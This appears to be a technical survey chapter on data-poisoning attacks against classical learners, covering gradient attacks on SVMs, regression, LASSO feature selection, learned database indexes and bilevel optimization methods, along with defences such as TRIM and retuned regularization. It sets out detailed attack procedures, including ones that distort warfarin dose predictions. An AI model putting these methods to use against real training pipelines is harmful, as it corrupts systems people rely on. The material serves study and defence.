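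Proving that an attack is the best possible still takes a lot of computation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does so with a solver that can rule out any better solution, but on small problems, such as an attack on eight examples from a classic dataset of iris flowers. An attacker rarely needs that proof. For logistic regression, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) measures damage with a local solver, on the grounds that this requires an effective attack, not an optimal one.

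### SVMs with curved boundaries

An SVM with a kernel replaces each dot product xᵢ·xⱼ with a similarity function K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is equivalent to a dot product in a richer feature space. The derivation carries over because the features appear only inside Q, so the attacker needs only the derivative of K with respect to the poisoned point xₚ. This derivative is xᵢ for a linear kernel and 2βK(xᵢ, xₚ)(xᵢ − xₚ) for an RBF kernel, K(xᵢ, xₚ) = exp(−β‖xᵢ − xₚ‖²).

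Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed the poisoned point in the kernel's feature space, which left the attacker with no practical way to find a real input corresponding to it. In this attack, the attacker works with a real input throughout. The derivative of the RBF kernel shrinks towards zero as the poisoned point moves away from an example, so the attacker gains nothing by moving it further out.

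### Results on artificial data and handwritten digits

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on two overlapping clusters of two-dimensional points, with 25 training and 500 validation points per class. Because there were only two features, they could check the attack by retraining the SVM with the poisoned point at each position on a grid. Against the linear SVM, the attack moved the poisoned point to a corner of the permitted square. Against the RBF SVM, the point stopped at a peak in the hinge loss that also happened to give the highest classification error in the area.

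They then trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to distinguish the MNIST digits 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. A single poisoned image, a budget of ε = 1%, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%, so accuracy fell by at least 10 points. Most of the damage came from changing the pixels, since the unmodified, mislabelled copy that each run started from did far less.

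The attack also made each digit look more like a different one. The foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and a ring of noise formed around the 4, making it more like a 0.

The single-image result was the best of five restarts, as Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 chapter. Without restarts, and averaged over many random training sets, the attacker had to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The best-of-five figure therefore overstates what one image usually does, but it is a reasonable estimate of what one well-chosen image can do, because a real attacker can also restart and keep the point with the highest validation loss.

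In these averaged experiments, the attacker added several images to the same class, optimizing them one at a time. The error grew steadily with the share of poisoned images. It also varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attribute to the small training and validation sets.

The small training sets probably also made the SVMs easier to attack. Each image has 784 pixels, but with 100 images, the lines joining the margin points can span fewer than 100 independent directions. In the hundreds of remaining directions, nothing offsets the poisoned point's effect. The attack becomes much weaker as the training set grows.

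### What the attack assumes

The attacker in these experiments knows the learning algorithm and every training example. Biggio and colleagues call it generally unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the training data, but defend the assumption as a worst case. They suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data, for example by recording network traffic to attack an intrusion detector, but they did not test this.

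The attacker also chooses the label, which is impossible in a spam filter whose users mark their own messages, unless the attacker can write a message that users will predictably mislabel. The attacker then has to turn the final list of features back into a real object. This is trivial for an image of a digit, whose features are its pixels, but it can be hard for an email, because the filter may convert the text into features in a way the attacker cannot easily reverse.

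The attack also optimizes poisoned points one at a time, which may do less damage than optimizing them together. Biggio and colleagues left joint optimization to later work, so the experiments don't establish the most damage an attacker could do with several points.

### Whether the gradient is worth computing

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, questioned whether poisoning linear models requires such an elaborate attack. Their alternative puts mislabelled points where the other class is densest. It makes each point by blending a handful of real examples from that class and adjusting the proportions to increase the estimated density, so for MNIST it tunes only about 15 numbers instead of 784 pixels. It does not train the victim's model or need the victim's training data.

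The choice of location is surprising because the gradient attack tends to push points away from the bulk of the data. Yet on pairs of MNIST digits, with 400 training images, the simple method was much faster than the 2012 attack and did about as much damage to linear SVMs, sometimes more when regularization was weak. The table gives the time to produce enough points to make up 20% of the training set, a budget of ε = 25%. For logistic regression, it compares the simple method with the gradient attack of Demontis and colleagues.

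| Images | Victim | Gradient attack | Density method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit pairs | Linear SVM | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| MNIST digit pairs | Logistic regression | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 photograph pairs | Linear SVM | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| CIFAR-10 photograph pairs | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

In label flipping, too, the simple furthest-first rule nearly matched ALFA against linear SVMs. Linear models seem vulnerable enough that an attacker with a generous budget gains little from careful optimization. The density method has no comparable results against curved boundaries, which Cinà and colleagues left for future work.

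### Whether the poison works on an unknown model

Demontis and colleagues tested the surrogate approach that the 2012 paper had only suggested. Their attacker knows which features the victim model uses, but not its type or training data, and trains the surrogate on similar data.

A rough formula predicts when this should work. If the attacker moves a poisoned point a short distance r along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's validation loss rises by about

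r × ‖∇L‖ × cos θ

where ∇L is the victim's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the victim's gradient measures how vulnerable it is to begin with. The cosine measures how well the surrogate imitates it, so an angle of 60 degrees would halve the effect.

The researchers tested this on the digits 8 and 9, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The surrogates were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a strongly and a weakly regularized version. The attack did more damage to weakly regularized victims than to strongly regularized victims of the same type. For SVMs, this is because the gradient is proportional to αₚ, which can be as large as C. In the linear SVMs, C was 100 with weak regularization and 0.01 with strong regularization.

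The best surrogate usually had about as much regularization as the victim. Strongly regularized logistic and ridge models were an exception, and their poison transferred well to linear victims in general. An attacker might therefore benefit more from estimating the victim's regularization than from identifying its exact type. A smaller test on face photographs, with 300 training images, gave broadly similar results, although strongly and weakly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly in how well their poison transferred.

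Poison made for a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison made for the victim itself, which shows that the direct attack does not always find the best point. Demontis and colleagues explain that a surrogate with a smoother loss can lead the attacker past minor local maxima where the direct attack gets stuck. Experiments with full knowledge, often described as the worst case, may therefore understate the possible damage when they use a local search.

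Random forests were quite robust to the transferred poison, as were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularized linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models are flexible enough to fit a few odd examples without changing how they classify the rest. However, the tests used only poison made for simpler models. A forest has no gradient for an attack to follow, and the researchers considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem.

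## How are regression and feature selection poisoned?

For example, if a training set has 100 points, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1, all with y = x, least squares fits a line through the origin with slope Σxy/Σx² = 100/100 = 1, which predicts every point perfectly. An attacker with a budget of ε = 1% then adds one point at (10, −10). This subtracts 100 from the numerator and adds 100 to the denominator, so the slope becomes 0/200 = 0 and the model predicts zero for every input.

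If x and y must both stay between −1 and 1, the most harmful points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With k such points, the slope is (100 − k)/(100 + k). One point lowers it only to 0.98, and bringing it to zero takes 100 points, a budget of 100%. If only one coordinate is limited, a single point at (1, −100) or (100, −1) reduces the slope to zero. Without a limit on y, one point can produce any slope.

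Bounds on the data can therefore matter more than the number of poisoned points. Word counts, incomes and file sizes have no natural upper limit, so the developer has to choose one.

### Attacks on feature selection

Developers often discard most of the available features before or during training, to get a simpler model that generalizes better. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear methods that select features as they train. All three minimize the squared loss plus a penalty on the weights:

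- **LASSO** penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features.
- **Ridge regression** penalizes half the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them zero.
- **The elastic net** uses a mixture of the two penalties.

As in the gradient attack on SVMs, the model's optimality conditions determine how the weights respond when a poisoned point moves. With the squared loss there are no groups of points to track, so the equations are simpler. Let sₚ be the model's prediction for the poisoned point (xₚ, yₚ), A the average of xxᵀ over all n training points, and μ the average feature vector. For ridge regression, a small move dxₚ changes the weights and offset according to

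(A + γI) dw + μ db = −(1/n) [(w·dxₚ) xₚ + (sₚ − yₚ) dxₚ]

μ·dw + db = −(1/n) w·dxₚ

The right-hand side of the first equation is the poisoned point's influence on the weights, which grows with the point's features and its error. The matrix on the left limits how much the weights change in response. It is large in directions where the training data vary a lot, and the ridge penalty adds γ in every direction. LASSO adds nothing to the matrix, because the slope of |wⱼ| does not change as wⱼ grows. For LASSO, the equations are exact only for features with nonzero weights, since a weight at zero usually stays there when a point moves slightly.

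In the one-feature example, the equations reduce to dw/dx = (y − 2wx)/(100 + x²). At the point (1, −1) this is about −0.029, so the attacker should move the point to the right, and would continue until the point reached the limit on x.

Xiao and colleagues' attacker maximizes the model's regularized loss on the clean training data. It adjusts the poisoned points one at a time and, unlike the 2012 attack on SVMs, repeatedly revisits earlier ones. When features are whole numbers, the attacker tries changing those with the largest gradients, one at a time, and keeps the most damaging change.

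They tested the attack on software that detects malicious PDF files by counting 114 keywords in each file. The training sets had 300 files and the test sets 5,000. An attacker can insert any number of keywords into a PDF, so the researchers capped every count at 20. They note that without a cap the attacker could influence training arbitrarily, as in the one-point example.

Even with the cap, 75 poisoned files (ε = 25%, λ = 20%) raised LASSO's test error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less damage. Poison computed from a different sample of 300 files worked about as well as poison computed from the real training set.

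The choice of features changed much sooner than the error suggests. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the k most heavily weighted features before and after the attack using Kuncheva's consistency index,

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

where d is the total number of features and r the number that the two selections share. The index is 1 for identical selections and 0 when they overlap only as much as random ones would. With 114 features, two random selections of 30 share about eight. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero when poisoned files made up less than 5% of the training set, or at most 15 files.

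Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection goes beyond the evidence. An index near zero means that the new selection is almost unrelated to the old one, but the attacker was trying to raise the error, not to get particular features selected.

Ridge regression kept its ranking of features better, possibly because it spreads weight over many features, so each training point has less influence on any one of them. LASSO did worse despite its penalty's reputation for making models robust. Xiao and colleagues explain that selecting few features protects against random variation in the data, while poison pushes consistently in one direction.

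### Attacks on predicted quantities

The PDF detector had only two labels, but when a model predicts a quantity, the attacker can also choose the response y from a continuous range. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) used this freedom to attack linear regression, with all features and responses scaled to between 0 and 1.

They started from an adaptation of the 2015 attack, which copies random training points, replaces each response y with 1 − y and then optimizes the features. They varied it by rounding the starting response to 0 or 1, optimizing the response along with the features, or maximizing the error on separate validation data instead of the training loss. The best combination depended on the model and the dataset.

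When the features are fixed, an attacker can maximize the squared error of least squares or ridge regression on clean data by putting the poisoned responses at the ends of their range. The learned weights are a linear function of the responses, so the error is a convex function of the responses, and a convex function over an interval is largest at one of the ends.

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets: 5,700 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, where the model predicts the dose; loans from the Lending Club platform, where it predicts the interest rate; and 1,460 house sales, where it predicts the price. They drew 1,400 records from each and used a third of them for training. Poisoned points made up 4% to 20% of the training set.

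On house prices with 20% poison, the adapted 2015 attack gave LASSO a mean squared error of 0.054. The best new attack gave 0.369, and had already reached that error with 12% poison. That is worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give an error of at most 0.25. Across all the experiments, the largest increase in mean squared error over the clean model was 155.7-fold, which corresponds to a typical prediction error about 12 times as large.

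Such ratios depend heavily on how accurate the model was before poisoning. The loan data do not fit a straight line well, so the error was already high without poison and the attacks added relatively little. With 20% poison, LASSO's error on the loan data was 0.027 under the adapted attack and 0.038 under the best new one.

The warfarin results are easier to interpret. The table gives the minimum change in the predicted dose for different shares of patients at a poisoning rate of 20%.

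| Share of patients | Ridge regression | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median dose was 30 mg a week, so a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. Even with 8% poison, the predicted dose changed by 75% for half of the patients. Errors this large would be dangerous if anyone acted on them, but a clinic would probably notice them.

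### A faster attack, and a defence

Optimizing the poison for house prices took 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 against LASSO. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack that needed about a tenth of a second:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data, and draw random points from a normal distribution that matches them.
2. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
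3. Ask the model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger error.

This attacker needs no gradient and does not have to know the training algorithm. The attack was usually weaker than the optimized one, but it did equally well against ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data, and 11% better against LASSO on the loan data. In a rerun of the PDF experiment, it caused 40% higher error in ridge regression than the optimized attacks did. As with linear SVMs, much of the damage comes from putting extreme points in roughly the right place.

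Both attacks also worked when the attacker had only substitute data. In nine of twelve comparisons, the resulting error was within 12% of the error from poison made with the real training set. The largest exceptions were on house prices, where optimized poison from substitute data was 78% more damaging to LASSO but only about half as damaging to ridge regression.

Standard robust methods did not reliably stop the attacks. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, in one case made the error of poisoned ridge regression 3.28 times worse. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence, TRIM, that fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points the model predicts best, refits the model to those points and repeats until nothing changes. Its error was at most 1% above the clean model's, but TRIM needs to know how many points are poisoned, and the attacks were not designed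 to evade it. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) later applied a new black-box attack to a medical task and proposed another defence, which they found effective on 26 datasets.

### Categories and stronger optimization

Gradient attacks change features in small steps, which makes little sense for a feature such as a house's neighbourhood. Regression models usually give each neighbourhood its own column, with a 1 in the house's column and 0 in the others. Earlier attacks either treated these columns as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, or left the columns unchanged.

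In *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021), Suvak and colleagues left the categorical features unchanged. They wrote the model's optimality conditions as constraints and gave the whole problem to a nonlinear solver, which optimized the numerical features in batches. According to *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025), this produced stronger attacks than gradient ascent in almost every case.

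Guedes-Ayala and colleagues included categorical features in the optimization problem. A commercial solver could find the exact optimum only for problems with one poisoned point and at most two numerical and two categorical features, so they used a heuristic that starts by optimizing the numerical features. It then builds two versions of each poisoned point, one from the categories with the highest weights and one from those with the lowest. It keeps the version with the larger error if that makes the attack stronger, then retrains the model and moves to the next point. Finally, it optimizes the numerical features again.

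They compared the two methods on the house and warfarin data with 300 training examples. The table shows ridge regression's mean squared error on test data.

| Poisoned points, relative to clean ones | Houses, Suvak and colleagues | Houses, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues | Warfarin, Suvak and colleagues | Warfarin, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |
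| 8% | 0.0154 | 0.0163 | 0.0073 | 0.0075 |
| 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 0.0254 | 0.0257 |

The new attack raised the error more than the old one at every budget, but not by much. On the house price data, doubling the budget from 4% to 8% raised the error by 30%, while optimizing the categories at 4% raised it by 5%. The gain from optimizing the categories was even smaller on the warfarin data, although 38 of its 41 features are categorical. The gain was much larger with a weaker ridge penalty, ranging from 11% to 31% on the house price data. The strength of regularization therefore affects how much a better attack can achieve.

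### Regularization under attack

Most of these experiments fix the regularization strength before the attack, but a real developer might tune it again after the training data change. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) argued that Xiao and colleagues had ignored this retuning and so made regularized models look more fragile than they are.

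They modelled the attack as a contest over the model's loss on a small set of trusted validation data. The attacker moves the poisoned points to raise this loss, while the developer adjusts the regularization strength to lower it. After each round, the model is retrained on the poisoned data. In a two-dimensional example, one poisoned point sharply turned the decision boundary of an unregularized logistic regression model but hardly moved that of a strongly regularized one. The best regularization strength was highest when the point was where it could do the most damage.

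In larger experiments, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, trained logistic regression to separate pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (λ = 35%, ε = 54%). The researchers compared several ways of setting the strength:

- With no regularization, or with a strength tuned on clean data, the test error rose sharply under attack.
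- With very strong regularization it rose only moderately, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack.
- With a strength re-tuned on the trusted data, the model did about as well as an unregularized one without an attack and about as well as a strongly regularized one under a heavy attack.

The re-tuned regularization strength rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. The LASSO and ridge penalties gave similar protection. The attack still changed which features the model weighted most heavily, but less than it did without regularization.

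This is good evidence that a fixed strength exaggerates the damage, provided the developer has trusted data. The validation sets contained 500 or 1,000 clean images. A developer who has only the poisoned data cannot tune the strength in the same way, because ordinary cross-validation would put poison in both the training and the validation portions. More trusted data did not always help, because the attacker in these experiments could see it and use it to improve the poison.

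Regularization also does not help against every attack. In the example with a hundred points, a penalty would pull the slope towards zero, which is what the attacker wants. Regularization helps most when poison creates large weights in directions where the clean data vary little.

### Learned database indexes

A database index finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. A learned index does this by regression, fitting lines to the positions of the keys. It uses these lines to predict roughly where a key is, then searches nearby for its exact position. An attacker who can add records to the database can therefore poison the regression.

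This attacker has less freedom than the others because it chooses only the key. The sorted order determines the key's position, which is the response in this regression. But each new key increases the position of every later key by one, which changes the responses of many genuine points.

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, studied an index that uses as few line segments as possible while keeping every prediction within a set tolerance. They first asked which added keys would maximize the largest error of a single line. They proved that some optimal attack places every poisoned key directly next to a genuine key or in an unbroken run of poisoned keys that touches one, because an isolated run can always slide in at least one direction until it meets another key, without reducing the largest error.

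This result greatly reduces the search. In one example, the genuine keys are 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, and the attacker may add two more between 1 and 39. There are 496 possible pairs, but the attacker has to check at most 78 candidates. The best pair is 33 and 34. Neither is the best single key to add, so an attacker who adds the best single key at each step would miss this pair.

Sato and colleagues' full attack adds keys that force the index to end each segment early and start a new one. Adding 10% poisoned keys increased the number of segments, and the size of the index, by up to 120 times. They also calculated an upper limit on what any attack could achieve, and their attack reached at least 52% of the optimum in every test. The attacker had to know all the genuine keys and the tolerance. The poisoned index still returns correct answers, because it checks each prediction with an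 exact search, but it uses more memory and can be slower.

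## How is poisoning solved as a two-level optimization problem?

The attacks on SVMs and regression models share a structure. The attacker chooses some data, the victim trains on them, and the attacker's success depends on the resulting weights. Let P be the poisoned examples, T(w, P) the training loss of weights w on the clean and poisoned data together, and V(w) the loss of those weights on clean validation data. The attacker's task is to

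maximize V(w*) over P, subject to w* minimizing T(w, P) over w

where P contains ε times as many examples as the clean training set. In this bilevel problem, the victim's training is the inner problem and the choice of poison is the outer one.

Mei and Zhu set out a general version in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015). Their attacker looks for the smallest change to the training data that makes the victim learn a model the attacker has chosen. They replaced the victim's training problem with its optimality conditions, which reduces the two levels to one, and then adjusted the data by gradient descent. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, they applied this method to SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. They tested the logistic version on only one dataset, of spam emails,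 and did not prove that their attacks were the best possible.

### The derivative through training

The validation loss V depends on the poison P only through the trained weights w*. To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs the hypergradient, the derivative of V(w*) with respect to P. The implicit function theorem gives a formula for this derivative.

When training has finished, the gradient of T with respect to the weights is zero. If the attacker moves the poison by a small amount dP, the weights must move by some dw that brings the gradient back to zero:

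H dw + M dP = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of T with respect to the weights. It describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. M contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how hard a move of the poison pushes on each weight. Solving for dw gives dw = −H⁻¹M dP, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

∇ₚV = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V

where ∇V is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. For the least-squares line with 100 clean points and one poisoned point (x, y), H is 100 + x² and M is 2wx − y, which gives the formula dw/dx = (y − 2wx)/(100 + x²) from the regression example.

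The inverse Hessian makes the weights respond most in directions where the training loss is flat. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push moves the weights 100 times as far in the flatter direction. An attacker who ignores curvature will therefore often move the poison in the wrong direction.

This term takes the most computation. A model with d weights has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 weights, so its Hessian fits easily in memory, but ResNet-18 has about 11 million, and its Hessian would take up roughly 500 terabytes. The attacker also has to recompute the term every time the poison changes.

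An attacker who adds 1,260 MNIST images to 42,000 clean ones controls almost a million pixels, so the matrix dw/dP for logistic regression would have nearly 8 billion entries. The attacker can avoid building this matrix by first finding the vector v = H⁻¹∇V, which has only 7,850 entries, and then multiplying v by Mᵀ. Most of the methods below differ mainly in how they find or approximate v.

### When the derivative does not exist

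The formula assumes that the training loss is smooth, that training has reached an exact minimum, and that H is invertible. For a convex learner, a ridge penalty makes H invertible because it adds positive curvature in every direction. Without a penalty, several sets of weights may fit the data equally well.

Suppose two features are equal in every clean example and the response equals their shared value. Least squares then fits the data perfectly with any weights that add up to 1. If the attacker adds a point at (0.001, 0) with response −0.003, the only perfect fit has weights −3 and 4, respectively. A point a thousand times closer to the origin, with its response scaled down to match, has the same effect, but a point at the origin with response 0 has none. The damage to predictions on inputs whose two features differ can therefore jump as the point moves, and the attacker has no derivative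 to follow at the jump.

In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) study such cases for general convex inner problems, including those with a hinge loss. They take the optimistic view, which in poisoning means assuming that the learner chooses whichever of the equally good weights suit the attacker best. Their method adds a small squared penalty to the inner problem and smooths its kinks, then gradually removes both changes. They prove that the resulting solutions approach stationary points of the original problem, provided the inner problem is well behaved near the solution. At a stationary point, no small change improves the attack to first order, but a better attack may still exist elsewhere.

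### Exact solutions and influence functions

For small convex models, the attacker can solve the linear equations exactly, as in the attacks on SVMs, LASSO and ridge regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reaches the same formula using influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. An influence function gives the change in a model's parameters when one training example changes by an infinitesimal amount. For a poisoned example, that change is −H⁻¹ times the mixed derivatives of its loss. Lu and colleagues describe influence functions as generally accurate for convex models, but cite later work that found them inaccurate for neural networks. This is unsurprising, since a network rarely stops training at an exact minimum and its Hessian is often close to singular.

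### Unrolling the training steps

Another approach is to differentiate the training procedure instead of its end point. Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step size δ. Let Sₖ be the derivative of the weights with respect to the poison after k steps. Each step updates it according to

Sₖ₊₁ = (I − δH) Sₖ − δM

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, reduced according to the curvature, and the last term is the poison's direct effect on the current step. Computing the derivative this way requires no inverse and no exact minimum, so the attacker can apply it to a neural network. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González and colleagues used this idea in an attack that computes the derivative by retracing the training steps backwards.

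But a short run of steps gives a biased estimate of the derivative. With a single weight and constant curvature, k steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − δH)ᵏ of the true derivative. If δH is 0.1, ten steps recover 65% of it and fifty recover more than 99%. If δH is 0.001, fifty steps recover only 5%. Short unrolling therefore misses most of the response in flat directions, where poison can move the weights furthest. Using one step amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.

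Longer unrolling takes more time, and it takes more memory unless the attacker can reconstruct the intermediate weights. The back-gradient attack also optimizes its poisoned points one at a time. Lu and colleagues ran it on the full MNIST training set with a budget of 3%, or well over a thousand points. The attack took 27 hours against logistic regression, 239 hours against a three-layer neural network and 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against a convolutional network.

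### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues' own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), took 1.1, 15 and 75 hours on the same three models. Two changes account for most of the reduction in time.

The attacker finds v by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that solves Hv = ∇V without building H. Each iteration needs only the product of H with one vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Each iteration also improves on a rough initial guess, so the attacker can stop early and accept some error.

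They also optimize a generator, a small neural network that turns clean training images into poisoned ones, instead of optimizing the pixels directly. A single update to the generator changes all the poisoned images at once, so a larger budget does not lengthen the attack. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the generator to reproduce its input images, and train the victim's model on clean data.
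2. Feed the generator some training images with their labels, and add its output to the training set under the same labels.
3. Compute the hypergradient with respect to the generator's weights and take one step that raises the validation loss.
4. Take 20 ordinary training steps with the victim's model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 passes through the data.
6. Generate the final poison, then train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data to measure the damage.

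The 20 training steps matter because the hypergradient formula assumes a fully trained victim. Against logistic regression, the attack lowered accuracy by 2.79 points with 20 victim steps per attacker step, by 2.38 with one, and by 0.05 with none. Reversing the ratio to 20 attacker steps per victim step lowered accuracy by 3.06 points but took ten times as much computation.

The starting point matters even more. When Lu and colleagues skipped the generator's initial training, the accuracy drop for logistic regression shrank from 2.79 points to 0.26. They conclude that poison has to resemble the clean images to be effective, but this does not follow, because an unrestricted attacker could always choose poison that does. A simpler explanation that fits the result is that the search gets stuck near its starting point.

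Poison made for a convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression itself. Demontis and colleagues also found in their surrogate experiments that poison made for the target model was not the most damaging.

TGDA still takes a lot of computation on deep networks. To attack ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues split the training data into eight parts and ran the attack on eight graphics processors, which took 162 hours. They compared it with MetaPoison, an attack designed for targeted poisoning, which unrolls two training steps on each of 24 models. MetaPoison took 108 hours but did less than half as much damage.

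### Penalty methods that use only first derivatives

It is possible to avoid second derivatives entirely. Let T*(P) be the lowest training loss that any weights can achieve on the poisoned data. Saying that w minimizes the training loss is the same as saying that T(w, P) is no larger than T*(P). The attacker can turn this condition into a penalty and maximize

V(w) − κ [T(w, P) − T*(P)]

over both w and P, where κ is a large number. Two copies of the model take part. One has weights w, which drift towards a high validation loss while staying almost optimal on the training data. The other trains normally to estimate T*(P). The attacker then moves the poison in whatever direction lowers the first copy's training loss relative to the other's. In other words, the poison changes to suit the worse model.

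This gives nearly the same direction as the hypergradient. At the maximum over w, the gradient of V balances the gradient of the penalty, so w differs from the normally trained weights by about H⁻¹∇V/κ. The difference between the two copies' training losses, multiplied by κ, then changes with the poison at a rate of Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V, so lowering it means following the hypergradient. Ordinary training applies the inverse Hessian implicitly.

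These methods can run on problems where their guarantees don't hold. Solla and Royset point out that many analyses require the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number everywhere. Other analyses allow non-convex training losses but assume that, for every choice of the outer variable, the loss rises fast enough away from its global minima. Nobody can check that condition for a deep network on every possible poisoned dataset, so these methods are heuristics when applied to deep networks.

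### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, returned to the inverse Hessian with an approximation that takes less compute. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) ignores interactions between a network's layers, so it can treat each layer separately. For one layer, let a be the vector of inputs and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. KFAC averages aaᵀ over the data to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix B. It then approximates the layer's curvature by their Kronecker product, B ⊗ A, which is formed by replacing each entry of B with a copy of A multiplied by that entry.

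This product is easy to invert because (B ⊗ A)⁻¹ equals B⁻¹ ⊗ A⁻¹. If G is the part of ∇V for the layer, arranged in the shape of its weights, the corresponding part of v is B⁻¹GA⁻¹. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and B have a million each. Liao and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonals of A and B to keep the inverses stable.

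They first compared methods of approximating the inverse on linear regression with 100 random examples. Three iterations of conjugate gradients gave an error of 0.1% with 10 weights, 7.5% with 100 and 30% with 500. Ten iterations gave 7.8% with 500 weights, while KFAC stayed at 0.8% throughout. Conjugate gradients thus lost accuracy quickly when there were more weights than examples. The comparison is weak evidence of how accurate KFAC is on neural networks, because the KFAC formula is exact for linear regression.

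The poisoning experiments are a better test. Liao and colleagues ran TGDA at a budget of 3% with its original solver and with KFAC, and compared both with BOME, a first-order penalty method. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points and the time each attack took.

| Victim | TGDA with conjugate gradients | TGDA with KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 (0.7 h) | 5.40 (0.4 h) | 2.22 (0.4 h) |
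| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 (7.3 h) | 3.99 (3.2 h) | 1.63 (3.0 h) |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 (21.5 h) | 3.44 (6.2 h) | 2.15 (5.9 h) |

KFAC almost doubled the damage to logistic regression and took about half as long. Logistic regression has a convex training loss, so the smaller drop in 2022 must have come from the solver failing to find the best poison, rather than from difficulty predicting where the victim's training would end. There is no reason to think that KFAC finds the best poison either.

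The improvement on CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 4.29 points with the original solver on a similar convolutional network, more than either version achieved here. Their network was also more accurate before the attack (69.4% against 64.3%), so differences in training may matter as much as the choice of solver.

### The min-max shortcut

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang simplified the problem itself in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). They let the attacker and the victim share one loss. The attacker tries to make the training loss on the combined data as high as possible, and the victim tries to make it as low as possible:

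max over P, min over w, of T(w, P)

For a convex learner, the attacker can swap the order of the maximization over poisoned points and the minimization over weights. The problem is then to find the weights that minimize the loss on the clean data plus the loss on the worst possible poisoned point, multiplied by the number of poisoned points the budget allows. The attacker repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model, without computing a hypergradient. The minimum is also an upper bound on the combined loss, and therefore on the loss on the clean training data, since no example has a negative loss.

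This objective is flawed because it includes the loss on the attacker's own poisoned examples. A poisoned example can have a high loss because it had little influence on the victim's model.

The SVM with ten positive examples at (1, 0) and ten negative ones at (−1, 0) shows how this shortcut can mislead. A poisoned point at (1, 0) with a negative label has a hinge loss of 2 but doesn't move the boundary. If the point is at (1, 1) instead, the boundary turns by 45 degrees, which partly fits the point and lowers its loss to 1. The clean training examples have no loss in either case, so an attacker who maximizes the shared loss would choose (1, 0), where the point does no harm. Validation examples that vary in the second feature would reveal the difference, but the shortcut doesn't use them.

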